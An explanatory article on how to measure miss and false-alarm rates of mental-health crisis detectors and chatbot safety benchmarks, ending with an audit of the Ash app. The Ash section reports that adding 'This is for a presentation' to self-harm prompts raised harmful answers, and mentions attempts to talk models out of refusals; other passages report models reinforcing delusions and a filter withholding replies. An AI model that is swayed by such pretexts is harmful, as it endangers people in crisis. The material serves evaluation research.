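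OpenAI's moderation model, by contrast, caught only 41.9% of the crises in Verily's set but 88.2% of those in the second. The most likely reason is that the two sets contain different kinds of crisis. Only about 125 of Verily's 900 crisis messages involve suicide, and the general-purpose models caught fewer than one in ten of some other kinds of crisis message. Verily's filter caught more crises on both sets, but its lead over OpenAI's model shrank from 57 percentage points to 10.

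Real messages can also give misleading results if testers filter them first. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a detector for patients' chat messages at the telehealth company Cerebral. Fewer than 1% of the messages involved a crisis. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only messages containing at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crises, such as "hopelessness".

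A test set collected by searching for a list of crisis phrases leaves out crisis messages that contain none of them, so the test doesn't count the detector's misses on those messages. If the list covers 90% of crises, and the detector catches 95% of those and none of the rest, the test will show a sensitivity of 95%, but the service will catch only 85.5% of its crises. The harmless messages in the test also all contain a phrase that is common in crises, so they are easier to mistake for crises than the service's harmless messages as a whole. The test therefore understates the miss rate and overstates the false alarm rate.

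### Cases chosen because models fail on them

OpenAI builds its offline evaluations, the structured tests it runs before releasing a model, from conversations that are likely to draw a bad reply. On typical conversations, its models would score close to 100%, leaving little room to measure progress. A reply fails if it doesn't fully comply with the company's guide to good answers.

The October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave compliant replies 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The rate of bad replies in ordinary conversations about suicide is almost certainly lower than 9%, as OpenAI's warning about these error rates suggests.

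The company also estimated how much bad replies decreased in production, which allows a rough check on whether a hard test set measures improvement correctly.

| Subject | Bad replies on the hard set, before and after | Fall on the hard set | Estimated fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

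The hard sets correctly showed that the new model was better on all three subjects. For suicide, they also showed about the same improvement as OpenAI saw in production, though the production figure partly reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced. For the other two subjects, the hard sets showed a larger improvement than OpenAI saw in production.

The way testers choose hard cases could produce such a gap. Suppose a model gives a bad reply 10% of the time, purely at random, and testers run it on 10,000 conversations and keep the 1,000 where it failed. If they run the same model on those 1,000 again, it will fail on only about 100, so its score on them will rise from 0% to 90% although the model has not changed. In practice some conversations are hard every time, so the effect is smaller, but it still favours any new model over the one whose failures the testers collected.

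OpenAI doesn't say which model's failures guided its selection of test cases. The suicide set can't consist only of the previous GPT-5's failures, because that model complied 77% of the time. It complied only 27% of the time on the psychosis and mania set, so selection could have a larger effect there.

The scores also depend on the graders. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a slightly stricter or more lenient reading of the guide could plausibly move the 9% by several points. Hard test sets also vary in difficulty. OpenAI reports that its latest models are over 95% reliable on long conversations that it picked because they were likely to go wrong.

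### Late alarms and wrong labels

When a test set is made of whole conversations, testers must decide whether a late alarm or one with the wrong label counts as a miss. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, show how much these decisions matter. Their test set, CRADLE-Dialogue, has 600 conversations that GPT-5 wrote from Reddit posts, with instructions to make any crisis explicit early, in the middle or late in the conversation.

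Four mental-health professionals then labelled the conversations turn by turn. An "alert" marks the first ambiguous hint of a crisis, and a "confirm" marks the turn where a specific crisis, such as self-harm or domestic violence, becomes clear. The professionals found neither in 160 of the conversations (26.7%).

Under the strictest scoring, a model must give the right label at exactly the right turn. A looser version accepts the right label at any turn, and the loosest also leaves out the alerts. The table shows the share of labels that four models missed.

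| Model | Right label at the right turn | Right label at any turn | Explicit crises only, at any turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 30% | 21% |
| Byun and colleagues' own model | 45% | 26% | 20% |

None of these percentages is a false negative rate for crises. Under the strictest scoring method, a model that raises the right alarm one turn late is scored as both a miss and a false alarm. A model that detects ongoing abuse but labels it as past abuse receives both errors under all three methods. In one conversation, a user describes an abusive former partner in the past tense, though the abuse is still a problem, and all six models in the example labelled it as past. A detector that only had to decide whether to show a helpline number would have been right.

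The scoring therefore makes misses look more common than they would be for a simple crisis detector. The choice of conversations may make them look less common. Of the 440 labeled conversations, only 23 (5%) contain a hint but no explicit disclosure. If many real users never go beyond hinting, a detector will miss more of them than it does here. But the user in these conversations is talking to a friend, a therapist, a doctor, the police or a forum, and people may be blunter with a chatbot.

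The false alarm rate is probably much higher on CRADLE-Dialogue than it would be in ordinary traffic. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 24.5% of the user turns that had no label, which would mean about 245,000 false alarms per million ordinary messages if the same rate applied. But roughly two thirds of the unlabelled turns come from conversations that contain a crisis, so some of these errors must be flags that came slightly too early or too late. The other unlabelled turns also come from Reddit posts about people's troubles, which are far easier to mistake for a crisis than requests for recipes.

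Error rates also differed widely between models on the same turns. Qwen3-14B made far fewer false predictions than Qwen2.5-72B (285 versus 1,609), but it missed more of the labels under the strictest scoring (62% versus 35%).

### Noticing a crisis and answering it badly

Other multi-turn sets test chatbots' replies, and their failure rates count both missed crises and those the chatbot noticed but handled poorly. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the safety test whose five headings separate detection from the rest of the response. A language model plays 100 invented users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Another model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions.

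Even the detection heading measures more than detection. A chatbot gets the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", if it fails to recognise or respond to signs of risk, while a false alarm gets the milder "Suboptimal". Belli and colleagues warn against using this heading alone to measure how accurately a chatbot detects risk.

VERA-MH has too few conversations without risk to measure false alarms precisely. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per invented user, which gives only 20 without risk. A chatbot that raised no false alarms in those 20 could still have a false positive rate as high as 17%, and even 1% would be too high on a service where crises are rare. The upper limit is really above 17%, because two conversations with the same invented user are not independent.

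VERA-MH also covers only the text a model returns through its developer interface, so it leaves out pop-ups and handovers to human staff. The research organisation Transluce compared developer versions of models with the consumer apps, and found in August 2026 that the apps were not generally safer apart from their resource banners. A chatbot can fail VERA-MH in a conversation where a real user would have seen a helpline number, so the test probably overstates how often the full app fails.

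The invented users may not closely resemble real ones. Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate an earlier set of such users, and the ratings were mixed, both for realism and for how well the intended level of risk and openness came across. The mix of cases in the conversations may therefore differ from the one the designers chose. Belli and colleagues point out that people are usually much more direct with chatbots than in talk therapy. If the invented users are as guarded as therapy patients, the test will be harder than real use.

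*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating detection from response. Clinicians and crisis counsellors working with the company Scale AI wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Since every conversation involves a person in distress, the set can't measure false alarms. Each conversation comes with a list of about ten things clinicians wanted from a good reply, and three language models vote on whether the final reply does each of them.

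Among the 25 models tested, the best met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The other 28.6% is not a rate of missed crises, because some of it comes from a criterion about safety disclaimers, which the median model met only 8.3% of the time. That criterion appears in every conversation because the software that drafted the criteria used a fixed set of topics.

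In 35.3% of the DistressBench conversations where a model recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted for getting the user to help, such as naming a particular crisis service. These responses may still have offered some help, so the figure does not mean that a third of people in crisis are offered none.

Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5% included some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Averaged over all 25 models, their results work out as follows for every 1,000 conversations.

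| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The model met every criterion for recognising the crisis | 680 |
| It met those but missed at least one step towards help | 240 |
| It met those but offered no route to human help at any point | about 13 |

The last number could be anywhere from 7 to 23, because the check covered only 200 conversations. In the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". That is true only if incomplete or generic referrals count as failures.

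In the other 320 conversations, the model missed at least one criterion for recognising the crisis, but not all of these are missed crises. Clinicians agreed only 75.1% of the time on whether a reply met such a criterion, partly because they differed on whether the reply had to name the user's distress, so one that offers a helpline number without doing so could fail. Still, some models seem to miss crises outright. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria, and Rein and colleagues conclude that it often doesn't recognise that the user is disclosing a crisis.

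DistressBench also found a safety filter that reacted more to agitation than to suicide planning. One model returned no reply in 7.5% of all conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. Testers who treat a refusal as the safe outcome would count all of these missing replies as successes.

Models can score almost perfectly on recognising risk but lower on the next step, exploring it. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated conversations, 160 of which involved an active risk such as suicide or domestic violence. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, which measures whether the model sought the information needed to understand the danger.

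It is hard to tell whether real users would produce similar scores. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated users wrote much like real ones, but they could compare only conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the simulated crises are realistic.

### From test data to outside conversations

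Akpinar and colleagues' detectors, which look for risky behaviour in a chatbot's replies, show what can happen when a detector is used on data outside its test set. Their linear classifier was trained on synthetic conversations. The figures don't apply to detectors of users in crisis, but those detectors could make the same kinds of error. The table shows the share of flags that were correct, for the classifier alone and for the classifier followed by the judge.

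| Detector | Held-out test data | Conversations involving delusions | Replika excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 76.3% | 65.6% | 38.1% |
| Classifier, then judge | 86.0% | 96.6% | 76.3% |

The middle column comes from 177 chatbot replies in real conversations linked to delusions. The last column comes from excerpts of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users posted on Reddit. People checked only 100 flags there, so those two percentages are very uncertain.

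About a quarter of the linear classifier's flags were wrong on the test data, compared with more than 60% on the Replika excerpts. But the sequence had higher precision on the conversations involving delusions than on the test data, so moving to real conversations doesn't always lower precision.

Two things could explain the classifier's worse performance on the outside conversations. The risky behaviours may be rarer there, which lowers precision even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. The conversations may also contain language missing from its training data. Akpinar and colleagues had excluded role-play from that data, but Replika's replies often contain stage directions between asterisks. The judge flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body, and 77% of those contained such directions, compared with 25% of the replies it didn't flag. The judge may have treated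 fiction as literal claims. Similarly, if a crisis test set leaves out fiction about suicide, a classifier could perform worse in real conversations than it did on the test.

Akpinar and colleagues ran the detectors on 10,066 chatbot replies from WildChat to see how often they would flag ordinary conversations. The linear classifier flagged 3.2% of the replies, the sequence 1.5% and the judge alone 0.4%. On 6,237 replies from conversations involving delusions, the rates were 37.8%, 14.9% and 21.5%. Risky behaviour is probably much rarer in ordinary conversations, but the paper gives no precision for the WildChat flags, so the share of replies that were really risky is unknown.

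The WildChat rates are also odd because the sequence flagged nearly four times as many replies as the judge alone, even though it should flag a reply only if the judge flags it too. The judge's results vary from run to run, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the exact rates are best treated with caution.

Akpinar and colleagues could not estimate recall, the share of risky replies that the detectors caught, on any of the outside conversations, because their human check covered only flags and so could not count the risky replies that the detectors missed. For each of the 177 replies involving delusions, each detector made eight decisions, one for each risky behaviour, or 1,416 in all. A human checked the 91 cases that at least one detector flagged, but nobody checked the other 1,325.

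Suppose 60 of the 91 flags were correct. Precision would be 66%, regardless of how many more examples of risky behaviour the unchecked cases contained. If they contained 10 more, the detectors together would have caught 60 of 70, or 86%. If they contained 100 more, the detectors would have caught 60 of 160, or 38%.

### Comparing models on a hard set

Enrichment can push the published figures up or down, depending on whether the crises and the harmless messages in the test set are easier or harder to classify than real ones, and on what the testers count as a failure. A reader therefore can't correct for it by always adjusting the figures in the same direction.

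A test set much harder than real conversations can't predict error rates in use, but it can still show which of two models is better. Suppose one model fails in 1% of typical crisis conversations and another in 0.5%. In 1,000 such conversations, they would fail about 10 times and 5 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they failed in 20% and 10% of harder conversations, they would fail about 200 times and 100 times in 1,000, a clear difference.

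Researchers sometimes enrich a test set so that differences in base rates don't affect comparisons between methods. *Text Psychometrics* describes tests on conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free support service, in which half the conversations involved a given problem and half didn't. The researchers compared methods by how well they told the two groups apart, and tested performance at realistic base rates in a separate study.

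Transluce tested 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 on the same 157 simulated users, many of them difficult edge cases. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, and the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Those percentages don't estimate how often a model does this with real users. But because all the models faced the same simulated users, the difference is good evidence that the newer ones are safer in situations like these.

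Smaller differences in score are less reliable. On DistressBench, Rein and colleagues could statistically separate only 11 of the 24 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moved the top model to seventh place. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a reply that includes a safety plan has to be longer, but a company choosing a model would want to know whether a higher score reflected better help or just a longer reply.

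A ranking from a hard set may also not hold on easier cases, since one detector can be better at explicit crises and another at indirect ones. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies. A set of only emergencies can show which detector misses fewer crises, but it can't measure false alarms, so a detector that flagged every message would rank first. Checking a ranking against real use requires both benchmark results and data from real conversations on the same service. Stamatis and colleagues collected both for Ash by running published benchmarks on it and auditing its conversations.

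## How can missed crises be found when nothing flagged them?

If a company reviews only flagged conversations, every crisis it finds is one its detector caught, so the detector's measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many crises it missed. The company may still learn of a few misses, for instance when a relative complains. If reviewers confirm 600 flagged crises and hear of 2 others, the sensitivity appears to be 99.7%, but the figure is that high mostly because the company didn't look for crises in unflagged conversations.

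Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors give the reference test mainly to people whose first test was positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from the late 1970s. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

Social media companies have the same problem. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in 2021, its own systems found more than 97% before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and chose to focus on how much hate speech users still saw.

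### Correcting for the people nobody checked

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer.

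Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each of the 5 missed cancers represents ten, or 50 in total. Three in four patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, so the 50 cancers found in that group represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

In general, each case gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being reviewed:

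false negative rate = weighted missed crises / (weighted caught crises + weighted missed crises)

*PinSieve (2026)* uses this formula for a content-quality system in which people check only some of the items that the software passes automatically.

The correction assumes that nothing except the test result affected who was checked. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they had worrying symptoms, cancer was probably rarer among the other 360, and the correction overstates the misses. A company can avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations rather than the ones that someone complained about.

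### An audit of 100,000 conversations

Suppose a detector reads 100,000 conversations and flags 1,000. Clinicians read all the flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the rest.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Crises found | Weight | Estimated crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 99 | 198 |

The estimated false negative rate is 198 / 798, or 25%. Without the weights it would be 2 / 602, or 0.3%.

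The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on two conversations. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 1,000 runs from 0.024% to 0.72%, or 24 to 713 missed crises among the 99,000, so the false negative rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 54%. If the clinicians had found one missed crisis instead of two, the estimated rate would have been 14%, and with three it would have been 33%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. In one study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, 122 of the 435 participants had the reference test. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because no participant who tested negative on the first test turned out to have the disease. If one had, the figure would have fallen to 70%.

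*PinSieve* limits this instability by capping very large weights, which can bias the estimates. Capping the weight at 50 in the invented audit would cut the estimated misses from 198 to 100 and the false negative rate from 25% to 14%.

### When reviewers find no misses

Finding no missed crises in the 1,000 unflagged conversations would not show that there were none. If a share p of unflagged conversations are crises, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, we find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

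(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

With no misses in 1,000 conversations, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Across 99,000 conversations, that allows for up to 297 missed crises. Since the detector caught 600, it could be missing about a third of all crises.

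The 0.3% is a bound on the false omission rate, because n counted unflagged conversations. A bound on the false negative rate needs an n that counts crises. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, for example, Stamatis and colleagues found 6 crises and no end-to-end failures. Their bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, applies to failures as a share of all conversations. As a share of crises, the upper bound is 39%, because n is only 6. (The rule of three would give 50%, but it is too rough for such a small n.)

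### What random sampling costs

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of crises, a tester needs about 300 randomly sampled crises and no misses among them. The table shows how many conversations clinicians would have to read, on average, to find 100 or 300 crises.

| Prevalence | To find 100 crises | To find 300 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
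| 0.05% | 200,000 | 600,000 |

Reviewing 200,000 conversations at three minutes each would take one clinician 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The resulting estimate of the detector's false negative rate still wouldn't be very precise. If the detector had missed 10 of the 100 crises, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 18%.

If reviewers check all the flags separately, as in the invented audit, they can count the crises that the detector caught with little work. Counting the crises it missed takes much more. Estimating their number to within 20% requires finding about 100 of them. If one unflagged conversation in 500 is a missed crisis, clinicians would have to read about 48,000 unflagged conversations. At its tested error rates, Verily's filter would miss one crisis per 198,000 unflagged messages in ordinary traffic, so the same precision would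 require reading about 19 million messages.

### Reading more where the scores are higher

Unflagged conversations that score just below the detector's threshold are more likely to involve a crisis than those that score near zero, so reviewers can find more missed crises by concentrating on the higher scores. They sort the unflagged conversations into bands by score and read a random sample from each band, taking a larger share of the higher bands. To estimate the total number missed, they weight each crisis they find by the number of conversations in its band divided by the number they read from that band.

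Here is how clinicians might spend the same 1,000 readings in the invented audit.

| Score | Conversations | Reviewed | Crises found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 350 | 14 | 11.4 | 160 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 300 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Low | 80,000 | 350 | 0 | 229 | 0 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 15 | | 210 |

The clinicians find 15 missed crises instead of 2, and the estimated false negative rate is 210 / 810, or 26%.

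Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this method on news comments. Their keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. The best version of score-based sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling to measure the filter's misses. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people judge each sampled comment. Of the comments the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. Wei and colleagues call this figure the "false negative rate", but it is the false omission rate; the false negative rate, the share of toxic comments the filter missed, was 67%.

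The savings vary widely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined score bands with heavier sampling of suspicious items within each band. Random sampling would have needed about nine times as many labels to measure a digit classifier's error rate with the same precision. On a breast cancer dataset, heavier sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors. Adding bands made the method 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a search for paragraphs about wages, and taking equal samples from ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

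The image-sharing service Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Every item has some chance of selection, even if its risk score is close to zero. When Pinterest changes the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that their estimates agree within the margin of error.

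When applied to crisis detectors, the method is least reliable in the low band. Finding no crises in 350 low-band conversations gives an upper bound of 3/350, or 0.86%, which would mean 686 missed crises among the band's 80,000 conversations. Including them would raise the false negative rate from 26% to 60%. The method is efficient only if low-scoring crises are very rare, and reading 350 conversations can't establish that. A single crisis found in that sample would add 229 to the estimated number of misses, more than doubling it.

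The usual formulas for confidence intervals can hide this problem, because a band in which reviewers find no missed crises adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty. *Pro-Active Inference (2026)*, which uses a model's predictions to choose what people label, reports "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events, meaning its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

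### A second detector

Another way to find misses is to run a second detector on every conversation and review those that only the second one flags. Each real crisis among them is one the first detector missed. This gives a minimum number of misses and, under one further assumption, an estimate of the total.

Suppose the first detector caught 600 crises. The second caught 480 of those, or 80%, and also found 120 that the first had missed. If the detectors' errors are independent, the second catches 80% of crises whether or not the first caught them. The 120 are then 80% of the first detector's misses, so it missed 150 in total, including 30 that neither detector caught. Its false negative rate is 150 / (600 + 150), or 20%. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

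The two detectors' misses are unlikely to be independent, because a veiled hint that one detector misses is probably hard for the other to catch too. Suppose another 200 people hinted at suicide so indirectly that neither detector flagged them. The first detector would then have missed 350 of 950 crises, or 37%, but the reviewers would still see the same 480 and 120. Two detectors that work differently may miss fewer of the same crises, but the counts alone can't show how many both missed.

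Reviewing a random sample of the conversations that neither detector flagged can help find missed crises. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend Begg and Greenes's method to several tests by calculating separate rates for each combination of results. With two detectors, there are four groups of conversations: those flagged by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The last group is by far the largest, so sampling it is expensive for the same reason as before.

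Stamatis and colleagues used a language-model judge as the second detector for Ash, but they don't estimate the rate of failures that both systems and the clinicians missed.

### Combining a judge with human labels

A language-model judge can read far more conversations than clinicians can. Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day, and Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was also starting to use AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is. But a judge makes mistakes, so its count needs correcting.

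One method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A newer one, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error directly. In the invented audit, clinicians would read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations, and the judge would read those and the other 98,000. The estimate is:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the other conversations − (judge's rate on the sample − clinicians' rate on the sample)

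Suppose the judge marks 1.1% of the other conversations as crises and 1.0% of the sample, while the clinicians find crises in 0.2% of the sample. The judge's rate on the sample is 0.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from 1.1% gives an estimated rate of 0.3%, or about 297 missed crises. The clinicians' sample alone would give 198. The estimate is higher because the judge marked a smaller share of the sample than of the other conversations, which suggests that the sample happened to contain fewer crises than average.

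*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. It requires that neither the judge's labels nor the true labels affect which conversations the clinicians read.

For very rare events, however, the basic version can give a less precise estimate than the clinicians' sample alone. Here the judge and the clinicians disagree on at least 8 of the 1,000 conversations, while only 2 are crises. Correcting for the disagreements adds more random error than using the judge removes, so the standard error is about twice as large as it would be without the judge.

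An improved version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. For rare events, a judge can reduce the variance by at most roughly its sensitivity times its positive predictive value. If it finds every missed crisis but only a fifth of its marks are correct, it removes about 20% of the variance. 1,000 human labels are then as informative as about 1,250 would be without the judge, which helps but doesn't solve the cost problem. If 80% of its marks were correct, the same 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 5,000.

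These methods also need enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results (2026)* cites a finding that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15 labels. Fifteen is far too few for this audit, because if 0.2% of unflagged conversations are missed crises, a random sample of 15 would contain none 97% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares using human labels to correct a judge with using them directly to estimate the rate, and finds that the judge improves precision only under some conditions.

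Reusing old labels saves work but is risky, because a judge's error rates can change with the material it evaluates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested judges on two models' answers to biology questions. It scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. In one biology comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct ranking. A company could make the same mistake if it measured a judge's error rates once and used them to compare miss rates before and after an update.

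Even with fresh labels, people will find a crisis that every automated system scores low only if they happen to read that conversation. If 50 such crises were spread among 80,000 low-scoring conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 53% of the time.

### When the reviewers are wrong

All these designs rely on the clinicians' labels being correct. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable, and it is probably easier to judge whether a user is in crisis. But clinicians don't disagree only about borderline cases. When Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate how chatbots handled suicide risk, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, which accounted for 27.5% of all disagreements.

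When crises are rare, even very accurate reviewers can mislabel more harmless conversations as crises than there are real crises. Suppose the clinicians in the invented audit make this mistake on only 0.5% of harmless conversations. In the random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations, they would wrongly count about 5 as missed crises, in addition to the 2 real ones. Each sampled conversation has a weight of 99, so the 7 become 693 estimated misses, and the estimated false negative rate rises from 25% to 54%.

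A second clinician can recheck the 7 positive labels in a few minutes, which should remove most of the false ones. But this won't find any crisis the first clinician overlooked. If the first clinician overlooked one of the 2 real misses, the estimated false negative rate would fall to 14%. Rechecking only the positives therefore tends to make a detector look better than it is. The second clinician should also reread at least a random share of the negatives, although reading all of them would double the work.

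Reading more conversations doesn't fix wrong labels. Dobi and colleagues found that, for many of Pinterest's policies, ambiguous cases and shifts in the kinds of content posted caused more of the daily change in the estimates than sampling error did. When label quality is the problem, they recommend improving the judge's instructions and adding targeted human checks instead of enlarging the sample.

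Some disagreement is about what counts as a crisis. Suppose the clinicians would find 450 crises among the flagged conversations and 1 in the unflagged sample under a strict definition, but 700 and 4 under a loose one. The false negative rate would be 18% under the strict definition and 36% under the loose one. A company could publish both rates to show how much the result depends on the definition.

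### Privacy and consent

Random sampling is the best protection against shared blind spots, but it is also the most intrusive design, because nearly all the conversations clinicians read contain no crisis. Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and they may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if they learn that staff could read them. But a company that never reads unflagged conversations can't know whether its detector is missing the people who most need it.

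Removing names and limiting access reduce the privacy risk, though the details of someone's story can still identify them. A language-model judge reduces how many conversations people read, but it still processes the rest. Akpinar and colleagues analyse the chatbot's replies instead of users' messages, partly to limit the labelling of sensitive user data. That wouldn't work well for finding missed crises, because if the chatbot also missed the crisis, its reply may look ordinary.

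A company can instead review only the conversations of users who agree to it, but those users may differ from the rest. Suppose 40% of people in crisis have agreed, and the detector misses 10% of their crises but 25% of crises among the others, who write more guardedly. The overall false negative rate is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 19%, but the company would measure 10%.

Weighting can't reliably correct this. A conversation with a one in 99 chance of review can stand for 99 conversations, but those with no chance of review never enter the sample, so their miss rate has to be assumed. The company could adjust for known differences, such as age or how often people use the service, but not for how openly they write about suicide. The error could also go the other way if people in the most distress, or who express it in the most unusual ways, were more willing to share their data. The Ash audit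 used only conversations from users who had opted into research, and Stamatis and colleagues note that these users may differ from others in their distress, trust and engagement.

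## What did an audit of 20,000 real conversations show?

Slingshot AI markets Ash as a consumer app for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". Some users turn to Ash in a crisis, even though the company warns on the app's website that Ash isn't built for crises and tells people in an emergency to contact 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash and reported that its safety system flagged 76 sessions, or 1.02% of sessions. Clinicians read all 76 and confirmed that every user had received a crisis line or emergency contact. But they read only flagged sessions, so they could not have found a crisis that the system missed. The study also excluded people who reported active suicidal thoughts.

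Stamatis and colleagues looked for the missed crises. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. The first version of their paper came out in early 2026, and the latest version adds three comparison models and a random sample of 600 conversations.

The audit covered two layers of protection. One is the chatbot itself, which can notice a crisis and offer help in its reply. The other is the separate two-step detector that screens users' messages. The team calls this detector the safety classifier and trained it on real usage instead of invented examples. In one conversation, a user explained a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't trigger, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources.

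### How Ash did on the benchmarks

The team ran four published safety tests on Ash's chatbot without the classifier, and on six general-purpose models through their developer interfaces. The table shows the results for suicide and self-harm on the two tests that distinguished between the models.

| Model | Direct answers to 30 suicide questions | Harmful answers to self-harm prompts | Harmful answers when the user adds "This is for a presentation" |
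|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 11.3% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19.1% | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 26.7% | 12.7% | 58.1% |

The self-harm prompts come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and a language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Ash's 0.4% is the lowest rate in the table, but adding a five-word excuse to the prompts raised it to 10%, which is not significantly different from Gemini's rate. Ash gave harmful answers more often to the group's prompts about eating disorders (8.4%) and substance abuse (9.9%). DeepSeek V3's rate on substance abuse was lower, at 4.1%. The other two tests used plainly unsafe requests and attempts to talk a model out of its refusal, and every model scored close to 100% on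 both.

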